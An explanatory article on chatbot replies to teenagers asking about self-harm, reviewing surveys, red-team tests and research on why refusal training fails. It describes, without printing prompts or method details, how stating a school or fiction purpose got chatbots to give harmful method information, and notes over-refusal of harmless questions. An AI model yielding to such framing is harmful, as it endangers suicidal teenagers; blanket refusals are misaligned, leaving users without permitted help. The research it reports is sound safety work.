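# Why chatbots have given teenagers self-harm information, and how they can direct them to human help

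## Self-harm requests to chatbots and what a safe reply contains

If you are thinking about hurting yourself, you can reach a person now. In the United States, you can call or text 988, which is free, confidential and open at all hours, or call 911 if you are in immediate danger. Elsewhere, Find A Helpline lists free phone, text and chat lines in more than 175 countries. Please also tell an adult you feel safe with, whether that is a parent, a teacher or a friend's mother, and ask them to stay with you.

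A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and people use them for homework, work and, increasingly, personal advice. Some teenagers in distress ask them about self-harm or suicide. Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for method information, meaning details that would help someone carry out self-harm or suicide, as opposed to general facts about risk, prevention or treatment. But testers and bereaved families have described chatbots giving teenagers such details, sometimes without encouraging them to talk to a person.

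### How many young people turn to chatbots

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever used an AI chatbot for mental health advice. In November 2025, 19.2% said yes, equivalent to about 8.2 million people. A similar survey a year earlier found a share of 13.1%, according to The Washington Times (2026). Of those who had asked for advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. The survey counted advice about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so most of these conversations presumably have nothing to do with suicide. The 19.2% figure also combines children and young adults, and the odds of use were 3.65 times higher at ages 18 to 21 than at ages 12 to 14.

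Nearly two-thirds of the users (63.3%) had told nobody that they asked a chatbot. McBain, in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), called this as striking as the growth in chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* links the secrecy to the appeal of guidance that is personal and anonymous, and that no adult therefore sees. Not all of these young people are cut off from care, though. Those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to use a chatbot for it.

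OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* puts this at around one million people a week. The estimate covers users of all ages, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially as its measurements improve.

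### Two separate failures

A chatbot can fail a distressed teenager by supplying information about self-harm methods or by leaving out a referral, which is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat, such as a parent, a clinician or a crisis line. A reply may include a crisis number and still provide the method information. A reply may also refuse without suggesting anyone to contact, which leaves a teenager who was alone with the problem still alone with it. A test that counts only refusals would score this second reply as a complete success.

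*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to teenagers. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which grew out of 106 scenarios written by clinicians. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots, and a second model marked each conversation against 22 safety criteria. Where self-harm came up, the chatbots failed to respond adequately in close to 75% of cases. Where there were signs of suicidal thinking but no explicit mention of suicide or self-harm, they failed in 52%. In these failures, the chatbot missed the sign or left out something the clinicians' criteria required.

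The percentages are better evidence of which kinds of failure are common than of how often a real teenager would meet one. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any one of several versions of that scenario, which raises the percentages. No real teenagers took part. The automated marker matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of items, but most of those items only concerned whether a criterion applied, and agreement on the quality of the replies was lower.

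Recent findings on method information are more encouraging. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested eight chatbots in hundreds of conversations covering 16 mental health topics, Northeastern Global News reported in August 2026. Most models' safeguards on suicide and self-harm withstood repeated attempts to get around them, although the same researchers had earlier found very little protection on those two subjects. The safeguards on eating disorders, substance use and several other conditions were easy to get around. The two projects used different tests, so any comparison is tentative, but companies seem to have made more progress in getting chatbots to withhold information than in getting them to notice distress and refer the teenager to someone.

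### How a chatbot produces a reply, and what can stop a bad one

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which word fragment is likely to come next. It produces a reply by predicting one fragment, adding it to the conversation, and repeating this until the reply is complete. The program doesn't check a list of forbidden topics during this process. A model that has had only this initial training will continue almost any text, harmful or not, and everything that makes it safer is added later.

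In refusal training, developers collect sample replies, have people or other models grade them, and adjust the model to make replies like the well-graded ones more probable. When a request is about self-harm methods, replies that decline get the higher grades. This training makes a bad reply less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI says it also uses detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and that more than 170 clinicians wrote example answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. On a set of over 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model it released in October 2025 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose those conversations because they tend to provoke bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the error rate in everyday use. Across the sensitive topics, the clinicians' ratings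 matched each other 71 to 77% of the time.

The second layer is the system prompt, hidden instructions that the company running the product places before the user's first message. The model processes them as part of the text it is continuing. Mock and colleagues ran their whole test twice, once with no added instructions and once with a teen-aware prompt a few paragraphs long. The prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and explain that it was not human. With this prompt, the failure rate across all 22 criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 chatbots improved. Failures on emotional dependence, where a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it in place of people, dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions seem to work much better when they name a behaviour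 to avoid than when they require the chatbot to notice something the teenager has not said.

A classifier is a separate program that reads a conversation and estimates whether it shows a given risk. If the estimate passes a threshold, the product can block the reply, display a crisis line or hand the conversation to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the company said they apply safety guidelines more consistently.

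Even a fairly accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because few users are suicidal. At OpenAI's rate, about 150 of every 100,000 users in a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (hypothetical and fairly generous rates), it would raise 135 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only around 12% of its alarms would be right. OpenAI makes the same point by comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, and accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases. How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Showing a crisis line to someone who does not need it does very little harm. Messaging a parent or calling the emergency services by mistake does considerably more, which would justify a higher threshold for those actions.

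Account settings are the last layer of protection. They include the age listed on the account, optional parental controls, and any emergency contacts the user has named. These settings don't help a teenager who is logged out or whose listed age is wrong.

### Why method information matters

Withholding method information may help even though other information is available online, because suicidal crises come and go, and the most intense part tends to be short. For a study described in the Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts answered frequent questions on their phones over 42 days. Estimates based on less frequent questions, the traditional approach, suggested that periods of severe suicidal desire lasted about nine and a half hours. Using more frequent questions, the study's paper, *Mapping the timescale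 of suicidal thinking* (2023), estimates that they lasted 1.4 hours and that suicidal intent passed more quickly still.

Interviews with people who survived a suicide attempt suggest the same. *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009) reports interviews with 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital, whom researchers approached within three days of the attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) recalled ten minutes or less between their first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. Memory of such a moment may be unreliable, and neither study looked at teenagers alone. But if the worst of a crisis often passes within hours or less, putting time and distance between a person and the means of self-harm gives the crisis a chance to pass.

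National statistics from Sri Lanka support this. In *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied the country after its government phased in restrictions on access to means between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015 the suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3 deaths per 100,000 people. About 495 fewer people died by suicide in 2015 than expected from the preceding decade's trend, with a plausible range of 191 to 828. Suicides that the restrictions could not affect rose somewhat, which offset part of the benefit. The researchers considered falling unemployment and better health care as explanations, but judged that neither fitted so abrupt a change.

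All of this evidence concerns physical access, whereas a chatbot provides information. Suicide prevention specialists count awareness of a method as part of its availability, so they try to influence media portrayals of suicide as well as physical access. Applying the evidence to information is still an inference, and the Sri Lankan figures don't show how many lives a chatbot's refusal saves, but the inference seems sound enough to judge safeguards by. A determined person may find the details elsewhere, but searching takes time, and that delay is protective during a short crisis.

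The same reasoning underlies safe messaging, the practice that suicide-prevention bodies ask journalists, schools and websites to follow. It mainly means leaving out methods and places, not presenting suicide as inevitable or as a solution, and saying where help is available. Researchers who test chatbots follow it too. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios and transcripts because some contain requests for method information. Safe messaging still leaves room to talk about suicide. Teenagers can safely read about warning signs, treatment and ways to support a friend, so a chatbot that shuts down at the first mention of suicide also fails them.

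### What a safe first reply contains

The criteria that Mock and colleagues drew from clinical guidance for young people, read together with the evidence on access to means, ask five things of a first reply:

- It acknowledges the distress, without blame and without a lecture.
- It asks about immediate safety, including whether the teenager is hurt already or intends to act.
- It withholds method information.
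- It encourages distance from means, preferably with an adult's help.
- It names a person and a service.

A safe reply can be short. It might read, "I'm so sorry it's this bad tonight. Are you safe right now, or are you hurt? I won't go into ways of hurting yourself, but I want to help you get through the next hour. Could you move away from anything you might use to harm yourself? Is there an adult you'd feel okay telling, even just by text? You can also call or text 988 right now, and someone will answer."

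In a crisis that lasts minutes, someone close by can act sooner than a professional can. Of the patients in *The duration of the suicidal process*, 76.8% had some kind of contact with another person during the crisis, and the study concludes that partners, family and friends often have a chance to help that professionals lack. For a teenager, the right person is a trusted adult they feel safe telling, who may not be a parent. The *SAFE-Teen* criteria treat an unsafe or unavailable adult as a real constraint, so it is better to ask the teenager who feels safe than to assume it is someone at home.

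A crisis line is an option when nobody suitable is nearby. In the United States, 988 connects callers with trained crisis specialists, and the Wyoming Department of Health notes that people worried about someone else can also call, which parents may not know. The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People* cites a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than expected after the line's launch, with larger falls in states where more people used it. This is a correlation, though the pattern across states is consistent with the line helping. The 988 option for LGBTQ+ young people, reached by pressing 3, is running again. Bob Gebbia, head of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, welcomed its return in the *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support* (2026). Outside the United States,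 a chatbot needs the right number for the user's country, and numbers go out of date. ThroughLine, the company behind Find A Helpline, checks its listings daily and says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rely on it.

Spelling out the elements of a safe reply matters because detecting a risk does little by itself to prevent a failed reply. Some chatbots save the written reasoning they produce before replying, and Mock and colleagues used a model to review this reasoning for nine chatbots, across all the risks in their test. When the reasoning missed the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but did not plan every required action, 58% failed. When it mentioned the risk and planned every required action, 14% failed. Part of this gap may arise because obvious risks are easier to handle, and saved reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. When the reasoning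 mentioned a risk but dropped a required step, the stated reason was almost always that the teenager had already refused help.

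## Requests that give a harmless reason

A chatbot may also detect a risk and then discount it because of the reason the user gives for the request. The chatbot cannot check that reason, and a request presented as study or fiction resembles many harmless ones that its developers trained it to help with. The reason can therefore outweigh distress the user has already expressed, even though information about self-harm methods is just as dangerous to a suicidal teenager whatever reason they give.

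### Three tests from 2025

In July 2025, Northeastern researchers Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca reported nearly the opposite of their 2026 finding that most safeguards on suicide and self-harm held. For *Jailbreaking LLMs in Suicide and Self-Harm Contexts* (2025), they ran two test conversations, one about suicide and one about self-harm, on six widely available models. Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards through the way a request is put. Models gave detailed method information despite the intent the user had expressed. Only Pi AI refused, Northeastern Global News reported.

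Schoene and Canca tested only two conversations and adjusted their messages to each model, so their results show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. A researcher trying to defeat a safeguard will presumably succeed more often than a teenager who happens to mention a school project.

The following month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried to measure the problem in a report called *Fake Friend*. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds in the United States. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, another was preoccupied with losing weight, and the third was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers sent 20 prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT gave harmful advice about self-harm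 within two minutes.

The researchers then repeated each test 20 times through the API, which software developers use instead of the consumer app, and collected 1,200 replies. CCDH rated 53% of them harmful. That figure covers more than self-harm, since two of the three invented teenagers asked about other subjects. Of the harmful replies, 47% also suggested a follow-up, and some of these suggestions encouraged the user to continue with the harmful topic. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers easily got around the refusal by briefly stating a purpose.

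CCDH ran a smaller test that October on GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, and its predecessor GPT-4o. It rated 63 of GPT-5's 120 replies harmful (53%), compared with 52 of 120 for GPT-4o (43%), according to Futurism. OpenAI replied that the results did not reflect improvements it had made early that month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October and reports that the wider effort behind it cut replies that fall short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. CCDH and OpenAI applied different standards to different conversations, so neither set of figures refutes the other.

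Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues, in a paper in *Psychiatric Services* (2025), tested whether chatbots can tell dangerous questions from safe ones when the user gives no reason that could mislead them. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions about suicide, and two researchers coded the chatbots' replies, PsyPost reported. The team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times in October 2024, using cloud services for developers, according to 404 Media. This produced 9,000 replies. The researchers counted a reply as direct if it gave the requested information, and as indirect if it did something else, such as suggesting a crisis line.

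None of the three chatbots directly answered any question that the clinicians had rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots made little distinction between high and low risk. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. The low-risk questions that chatbots avoided included some about getting help, which can be answered briefly and safely by suggesting 988 and a trusted adult.

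The chatbots also differed widely in how willing they were to answer overall. Claude's odds of giving a direct answer were about twice ChatGPT's, HealthDay reported, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini avoided answering many dangerous questions, but it was reluctant to answer harmless ones too. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, study co-author Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University said that refusing every question that contains the word suicide is "not what we want."

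*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a similar pattern across four studies, in which chatbots broadly matched clinical judgement at the extremes of risk but not in between. However, in a study of risk among veterans, three chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. A stated purpose may be most harmful at intermediate levels of risk, where the model has no firm estimate of the risk to weigh against it. McBain's team did not test this, because it asked only single questions outside any conversation. It also measured whether answers were direct, and direct answers are not necessarily harmful.

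### The 2026 follow-up

Companies have since replaced or updated the models in all these tests, so the tests are now mainly useful as history. Schoene and Canca's 2026 study covered eight chatbots and 16 conditions. In some conversations the fictional user expressed a harmful intention openly, and in others the researchers concealed it behind a stated purpose.

Northeastern Global News reported that most models' safeguards now held on questions about suicide and self-harm, but the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% across the full set of sensitive mental health questions. Claude did best overall, and Grok performed as well as Claude's Sonnet model. All the models were more likely to fail when users hid their intent. The chatbots gave harmful detail even when the researchers said the person concerned was a minor, so stating an age was not a reliable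 safeguard.

Three models have the same score of 81%, which may mean that each failed on 13 of the 16 conditions, not in 81% of its conversations. The test included some hundreds of conversations across eight chatbots and 16 conditions, so each of the 128 combinations had only a handful. A ranking of chatbots on a single condition, such as bipolar disorder, would therefore mean little, but the contrast between suicide and most other conditions is large enough to take seriously.

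That contrast matches what the companies have chosen to work on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have clear policies on how their chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm, but those policies have not explicitly covered many of the other conditions in the study. Canca noted that some models were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about much more dangerous conditions. Schoene thought companies could extend the same protection to other conditions, and that it was unclear why they hadn't. The progress on suicide and self-harm supports the idea that they could, since those safeguards had also been failing a year earlier.

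In a larger test, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations, each with several exchanges. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with creative writing and other tasks related to suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said models are not good at detecting this distress and "they'll still help with the task."

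The two 2026 results are compatible because a model can learn to withhold method information almost regardless of the stated purpose and still treat a troubling piece of writing as an ordinary assignment. The teenager then gets the assignment back but, again, isn't asked how they are or referred to anyone for help.

A chatbot playing a fictional character can be less likely to refer a distressed user to human help. Rosellini and Mueller (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, measured how often eight models recommended a mental health professional, another health professional or a helpline after a user disclosed distress. Referral rates were much higher for users with mild symptoms than for users with none, but models varied greatly in how they responded to more severe symptoms. Referral rates fell substantially when an earlier instruction had the model adopt a fictional persona. The user's distress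 was just as real in those conversations, so a product that offers role-play needs a way for the model to step out of the role when a user discloses distress.

### Objections to the tests

Adults wrote all the messages in the tests by CCDH and by Schoene and Canca, and they may have written more bluntly or tidily than a suicidal 15-year-old would. Researchers can't avoid this limitation, because it would be indefensible to ask teenagers at risk to try to obtain method information. A model has little information about a user besides the text, so one that gives method information to an adult posing as a 13-year-old would very probably give it to a 13-year-old who wrote the same words. But the tests can't show how often 13-year-olds write those words.

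A second objection is that CCDH, which campaigns for regulation of AI companies, set its own standard for what counts as harmful. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The study gave CCDH's prompts to six general-purpose models and to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had a commercial interest in the general-purpose models doing badly. Even so, the study's automated marker rated only about 20% of GPT-5's first replies harmful, compared with 53% in CCDH's test. CCDH's definition of harm probably explains some of the gap, though the procedures differed and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests.

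The same marker gave much worse results for two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 (52%) and GPT-5.2 (about 43%). Newer models are not always more cautious, at least when researchers test them without the consumer app's protections.

Stamatis and colleagues also measured how stating a purpose affected the replies. After each first reply, they added a brief harmless reason and recorded the next reply, repeating this 100 times for every prompt. The table gives the share of replies that their marker rated harmful, with the lowest and highest rates among the six general-purpose models.

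| Subject | Ash, no reason given | Ash, reason given | General-purpose models, no reason given | General-purpose models, reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 10.0% | 8.2–44.0% | 10.5–58.1% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18.0% | 18.0–58.0% | 34.0–90.7% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 8.8% | 4.1–54.0% | 35.9–78.3% |

The share of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm rose for five of the six general-purpose models after the user gave a harmless reason, in one case from about 13% to 58%, and fell for the sixth. Ash's rate also rose, from almost zero to one reply in ten, so specialised training did not remove the weakness. These comparisons are more trustworthy than any single rate in the table because the same marker applied the same standard throughout. However, the study had no comparison group of users who continued without giving a reason, so the reason may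 not account for the whole rise.

The third objection is that many of these results do not come from the products teenagers use. McBain's team, CCDH (for its 1,200 replies), and Stamatis and colleagues all accessed the models through developer services. The apps add the company's system prompt, classifiers and account settings, which may stop replies that the model alone would give, so the percentages could overstate how often a teenager would see such replies.

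The objection is weaker against the finding that failures occur at all. CCDH posed as three invented teenagers on ordinary ChatGPT accounts and still received harmful advice, and Schoene and Canca had tested ChatGPT as a product in 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, used teen accounts with parental controls. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that the testers praised recent work on suicide prevention but found systematic failures on anxiety, depression, eating disorders, psychosis and other conditions. Common Sense Media (2025) also found that replies were good in brief exchanges but much weaker in long conversations, so tests with only one or two messages may understate the problem.

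Finally, a teenager could find much of this information elsewhere. Schoene and Canca accept that this was true of everything the models shared in their 2025 test, but argue that doctors, journalists and search engines have safeguards around suicide that chatbots lacked, and that chatbots assemble detailed guidance extremely fast. "There is merit in delaying the information," Canca told Northeastern Global News. Her view fits the evidence that the worst of a crisis tends to be short. A refusal therefore helps most when the chatbot uses the delay to bring in another person.

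### How well test scores predict real use

Reruns of the older tests show how much a model's score depends on the test. Stamatis and colleagues reran CCDH's prompts and also repeated Schoene and Canca's two test conversations thousands of times. All six general-purpose models withheld method information in nearly 100% of the repeated conversations, and they scored close to 100% on a set of plainly unsafe requests. But on CCDH's self-harm prompts, the same models gave harmful replies between 8% and 44% of the time before the user gave a reason.

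This may be partly because developers had months to learn from the published tests, and because the rerun did not adapt to each model's replies as a determined researcher would. A near-perfect score on an old test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to new wording, which real users mostly use.

Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, to see how it performs with real users. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two layers of protection. Its conversational model is supposed to recognise risk and provide crisis resources, while a separate classifier monitors what the user writes and can display a banner with ways to reach human support.

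A language model screened each of the 20,000 conversations four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80, and in 77 of those the conversational model had provided crisis resources without the classifier. The other three users, who had talked about self-harm without suicidal intent, received no crisis resources in that conversation, although two received them in another. In one conversation that the classifier missed, the user referred to risk only in a private code. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

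The paper reports three failures in 800 conversations, or 0.38%. This rate makes the result look better than it is, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.75%. That is still a good result, and it supports having two independent layers, since the second caught nearly everything the first missed.

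The flagging model might have missed some conversations, so clinicians also read 600 chosen at random, without knowing how the software had classified them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. By the paper's calculation, missed cases therefore make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But nearly all conversations involve no such risk, so that figure would be low even for a poor system. The figure that matters for a teenager at risk is the share of risky conversations in which help appears, and six out of six is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from 54% to 100%.

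The audit also does not settle whether tests for method information exaggerate the danger. It checked whether crisis resources appeared, not whether Ash gave out method information or whether a stated purpose caused it to misjudge a request. Ash's users had also chosen a mental health product, so they probably had less reason to disguise their distress than someone using a homework tool. The study does not break its results down by age. A comparable audit of ChatGPT, Gemini or similar products would need conversations that only the companies running them hold.

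Without such an audit, researchers can try to estimate real exposure from test scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this for American adolescents by multiplying together the number who use AI for mental health advice (5.4 million), how often they do so each month, a chatbot's share of that use, and the share of conversations on a given subject. It then factors in how often the chatbot's replies fall short and how serious the consequences could be. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

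That ratio partly reflects how many teenagers each product reaches, so it does not mean that one model's replies were 14 times worse. A popular chatbot with a low failure rate can expose more teenagers to bad replies than an obscure one with a high rate. The calculation also assumes a frequency of use and relies on rough proxies for each company's share. The failure rates are themselves uncertain because a language model marked the replies, and its marks exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of a sample of 30. Most of the mismatches occurred where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning.

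## Why training a model to refuse is not enough

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company began training its models not to give self-harm instructions in early 2023, yet testers still obtained harmful advice about self-harm from ChatGPT in 2025. Most current explanations of such failures go back to two research papers, from 2023 and 2024. These explanations point to conflicting goals in training, gaps in the training examples, and a tendency for safety training to affect mainly the opening words of a reply.

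### Helpfulness and safety can conflict

Developers train a chatbot for several goals. Initial training rewards predicting how text continues, later training rewards following instructions, and refusal training rewards declining certain requests. These goals rarely conflict. The best answer to an algebra question, for example, is the same under all of them. But they can conflict when a user asks about self-harm methods and gives a clear task and a respectable reason, because the request also resembles many harmless ones for which a full answer earned high grades. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this problem competing objectives.

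Training a model to be helpful and training it to refuse harmful requests adjust the same internal numbers, and neither gives it a rule that safety comes first. The reply depends on which learned tendency the wording of the request brings out more strongly. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would still have this conflict, because it comes from what training rewards, not from a lack of ability.

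They tested this explanation and a second one, about gaps in the training examples, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Requests designed to exploit the two weaknesses got past the safeguards on more than 96% of the test questions, including every question taken from the companies' own safety testing. Those models are long obsolete, but such a high rate suggested that the weakness was systematic and that fixing individual failures would not remove it.

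### Gaps in the refusal examples

A model's initial training covers a wide range of languages, styles and subjects, while refusal training uses a far smaller set of examples. The model can therefore understand and competently answer a request unlike any of those examples, but without the caution it would show towards a more typical one. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. They warn that the problem could get worse in larger models if their abilities grow faster than their safety training.

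This would help explain why newer models withhold method information almost every time on older published tests but do much worse when the wording is different. Developers can add examples when they discover a failure, but they can't list every way a teenager might express a need, particularly when slang changes quickly and a serious message may look like a joke. The same mechanism could also help explain the slower progress on eating disorders, if companies have written fewer examples on that subject than on suicide.

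*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further experiments that support this explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis and notes that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail in particular cases.

### Caution in the first words of a reply

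In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took a set of harmful replies and measured how much safety training had changed a model's predictions at each word fragment. The change was large over the first few fragments and much smaller after that.

The probability that a model gives a particular reply is the probability of the reply's opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Training can therefore bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero just by making its opening very unlikely. The probability of the rest, given that opening, may hardly change, so if a harmful opening does occur, the training does little to stop the model from continuing.

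Opening words alone can make even a model without safety training look safe. One such model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of test requests. When researchers made its replies begin with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, because text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Ordinary safety training also gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply. The example replies that people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for graders to penalise.

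A teenager using a consumer app can't choose the chatbot's opening words, but a request that looks like homework may lead the chatbot to begin as if it were helping with homework. The reply is then past the point where much of the model's learned caution acts. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Qi and colleagues studied small models and did not test the effect of a request's stated purpose.

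Later work confirms the problem but shows that it isn't inevitable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal calculations contain a signal of harm, which becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The model therefore has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary training does not reliably make it use that information when choosing the next word. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and found that, by its measure, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training. Between the 20th and 100th fragments, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, staged training was still 2.7 times as strong. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes shallow safety training as a known feature of current models, has the model write an assessment of the request before answering, which spreads the effect of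 training across the whole assessment.

Longer reasoning does not automatically have that effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four openly available models that write out their reasoning before they reply. A simple statistical program, given a model's internal state at the first fragment of reasoning, could predict whether the final reply would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model became both better at refusing harmful requests and more willing to answer harmless ones.

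This makes an encouraging result from the *SAFE-Teen* tests harder to interpret. Replies failed far less often when the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk and included a plan for every required step, but such a plan may partly be a sign that the model was going to respond well anyway. Ri and colleagues measured only whether models refused, so planning could still make a model more likely to ask about immediate safety or suggest talking to an adult.

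### Why intent is the weak point

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests by the user's apparent intent, but a nursing student, a clinician, a worried friend and a suicidal teenager can all use the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests, unrelated to self-harm, for exactly the same information. A refusal-trained OpenAI model declined the one that sounded more malicious and answered the other in full.

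A calm, factual tone is poor evidence that a user is safe. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) notes that people in a mental health crisis often ask about self-harm methods indirectly, in informational terms. Even a truthful reason for asking is not very reassuring, because a student with a real assignment about suicide or a teenager worried about a friend may also be suicidal.

A clinician who hears a troubling question can ask why the person wants to know, watch their reaction and call in someone else. Professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contrasted this with chatbots. A chatbot can also ask, but it can't check the answer. Earlier messages help. OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm in tests where earlier parts of a long conversation changed the meaning of a later request. But a new conversation has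 no earlier messages. Some errors about intent are therefore unavoidable, and developers have to decide which errors they would rather make.

### A threshold for withholding method information

That choice depends on how much harm each error does as well as how likely it is. Let p be the chance that the person asking is at risk, H the harm of giving that person method information, and B the benefit of the same answer to anybody else. The expected harm of answering is p × H and the expected benefit is (1 − p) × B, so a chatbot should withhold the information when:

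p × H > (1 − p) × B

Rearranged, this means withholding it whenever p is greater than B ÷ (B + H).

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000 times B, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. A user expresses distress, which puts p at 50%, and then says the question is for a school project, which lowers p to 5%. That is still about 50 times the threshold. The expected harm of answering would be 50 times B, and the expected benefit 0.95 times B. The chatbot should withhold the information both before and after the user mentions the project.

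Nobody has measured H or B, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 1,000. At a risk of 5%, withholding is better if H is more than 19 times B. H is smaller than the full harm of a death, because the person might not act on the answer or might find the information elsewhere. But B is small too, because a clinician or researcher who gets no method detail from a chatbot can consult professional sources and usually loses only some time. It would be hard to argue that the added danger to a suicidal teenager matters less than 19 such delays.

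A threshold of 0.1% is also lower than the share of ChatGPT's weekly users at risk of suicide, which OpenAI estimates at 0.15%. The share is presumably much higher among people who ask for method information.

For questions that safe messaging allows a chatbot to answer, such as what the warning signs are or how treatment works, the same calculation favours answering, because the information does very little harm. If H were one-hundredth of B, a chatbot should withhold the answer only when p exceeded 99%. A teenager at risk may benefit from this information more than anyone, which would make H negative and remove any reason to withhold it. The rule therefore restricts only one kind of detail, and a chatbot can still discuss the subject, including with a teenager who just wants to talk about how bad things are.

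### The harm that refusals can do

Refusing also deprives researchers and clinicians of a convenient source of information, and it may make a distressed person who wanted to talk feel rejected. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can cause psychological harm, which may raise the risk of physical harm.

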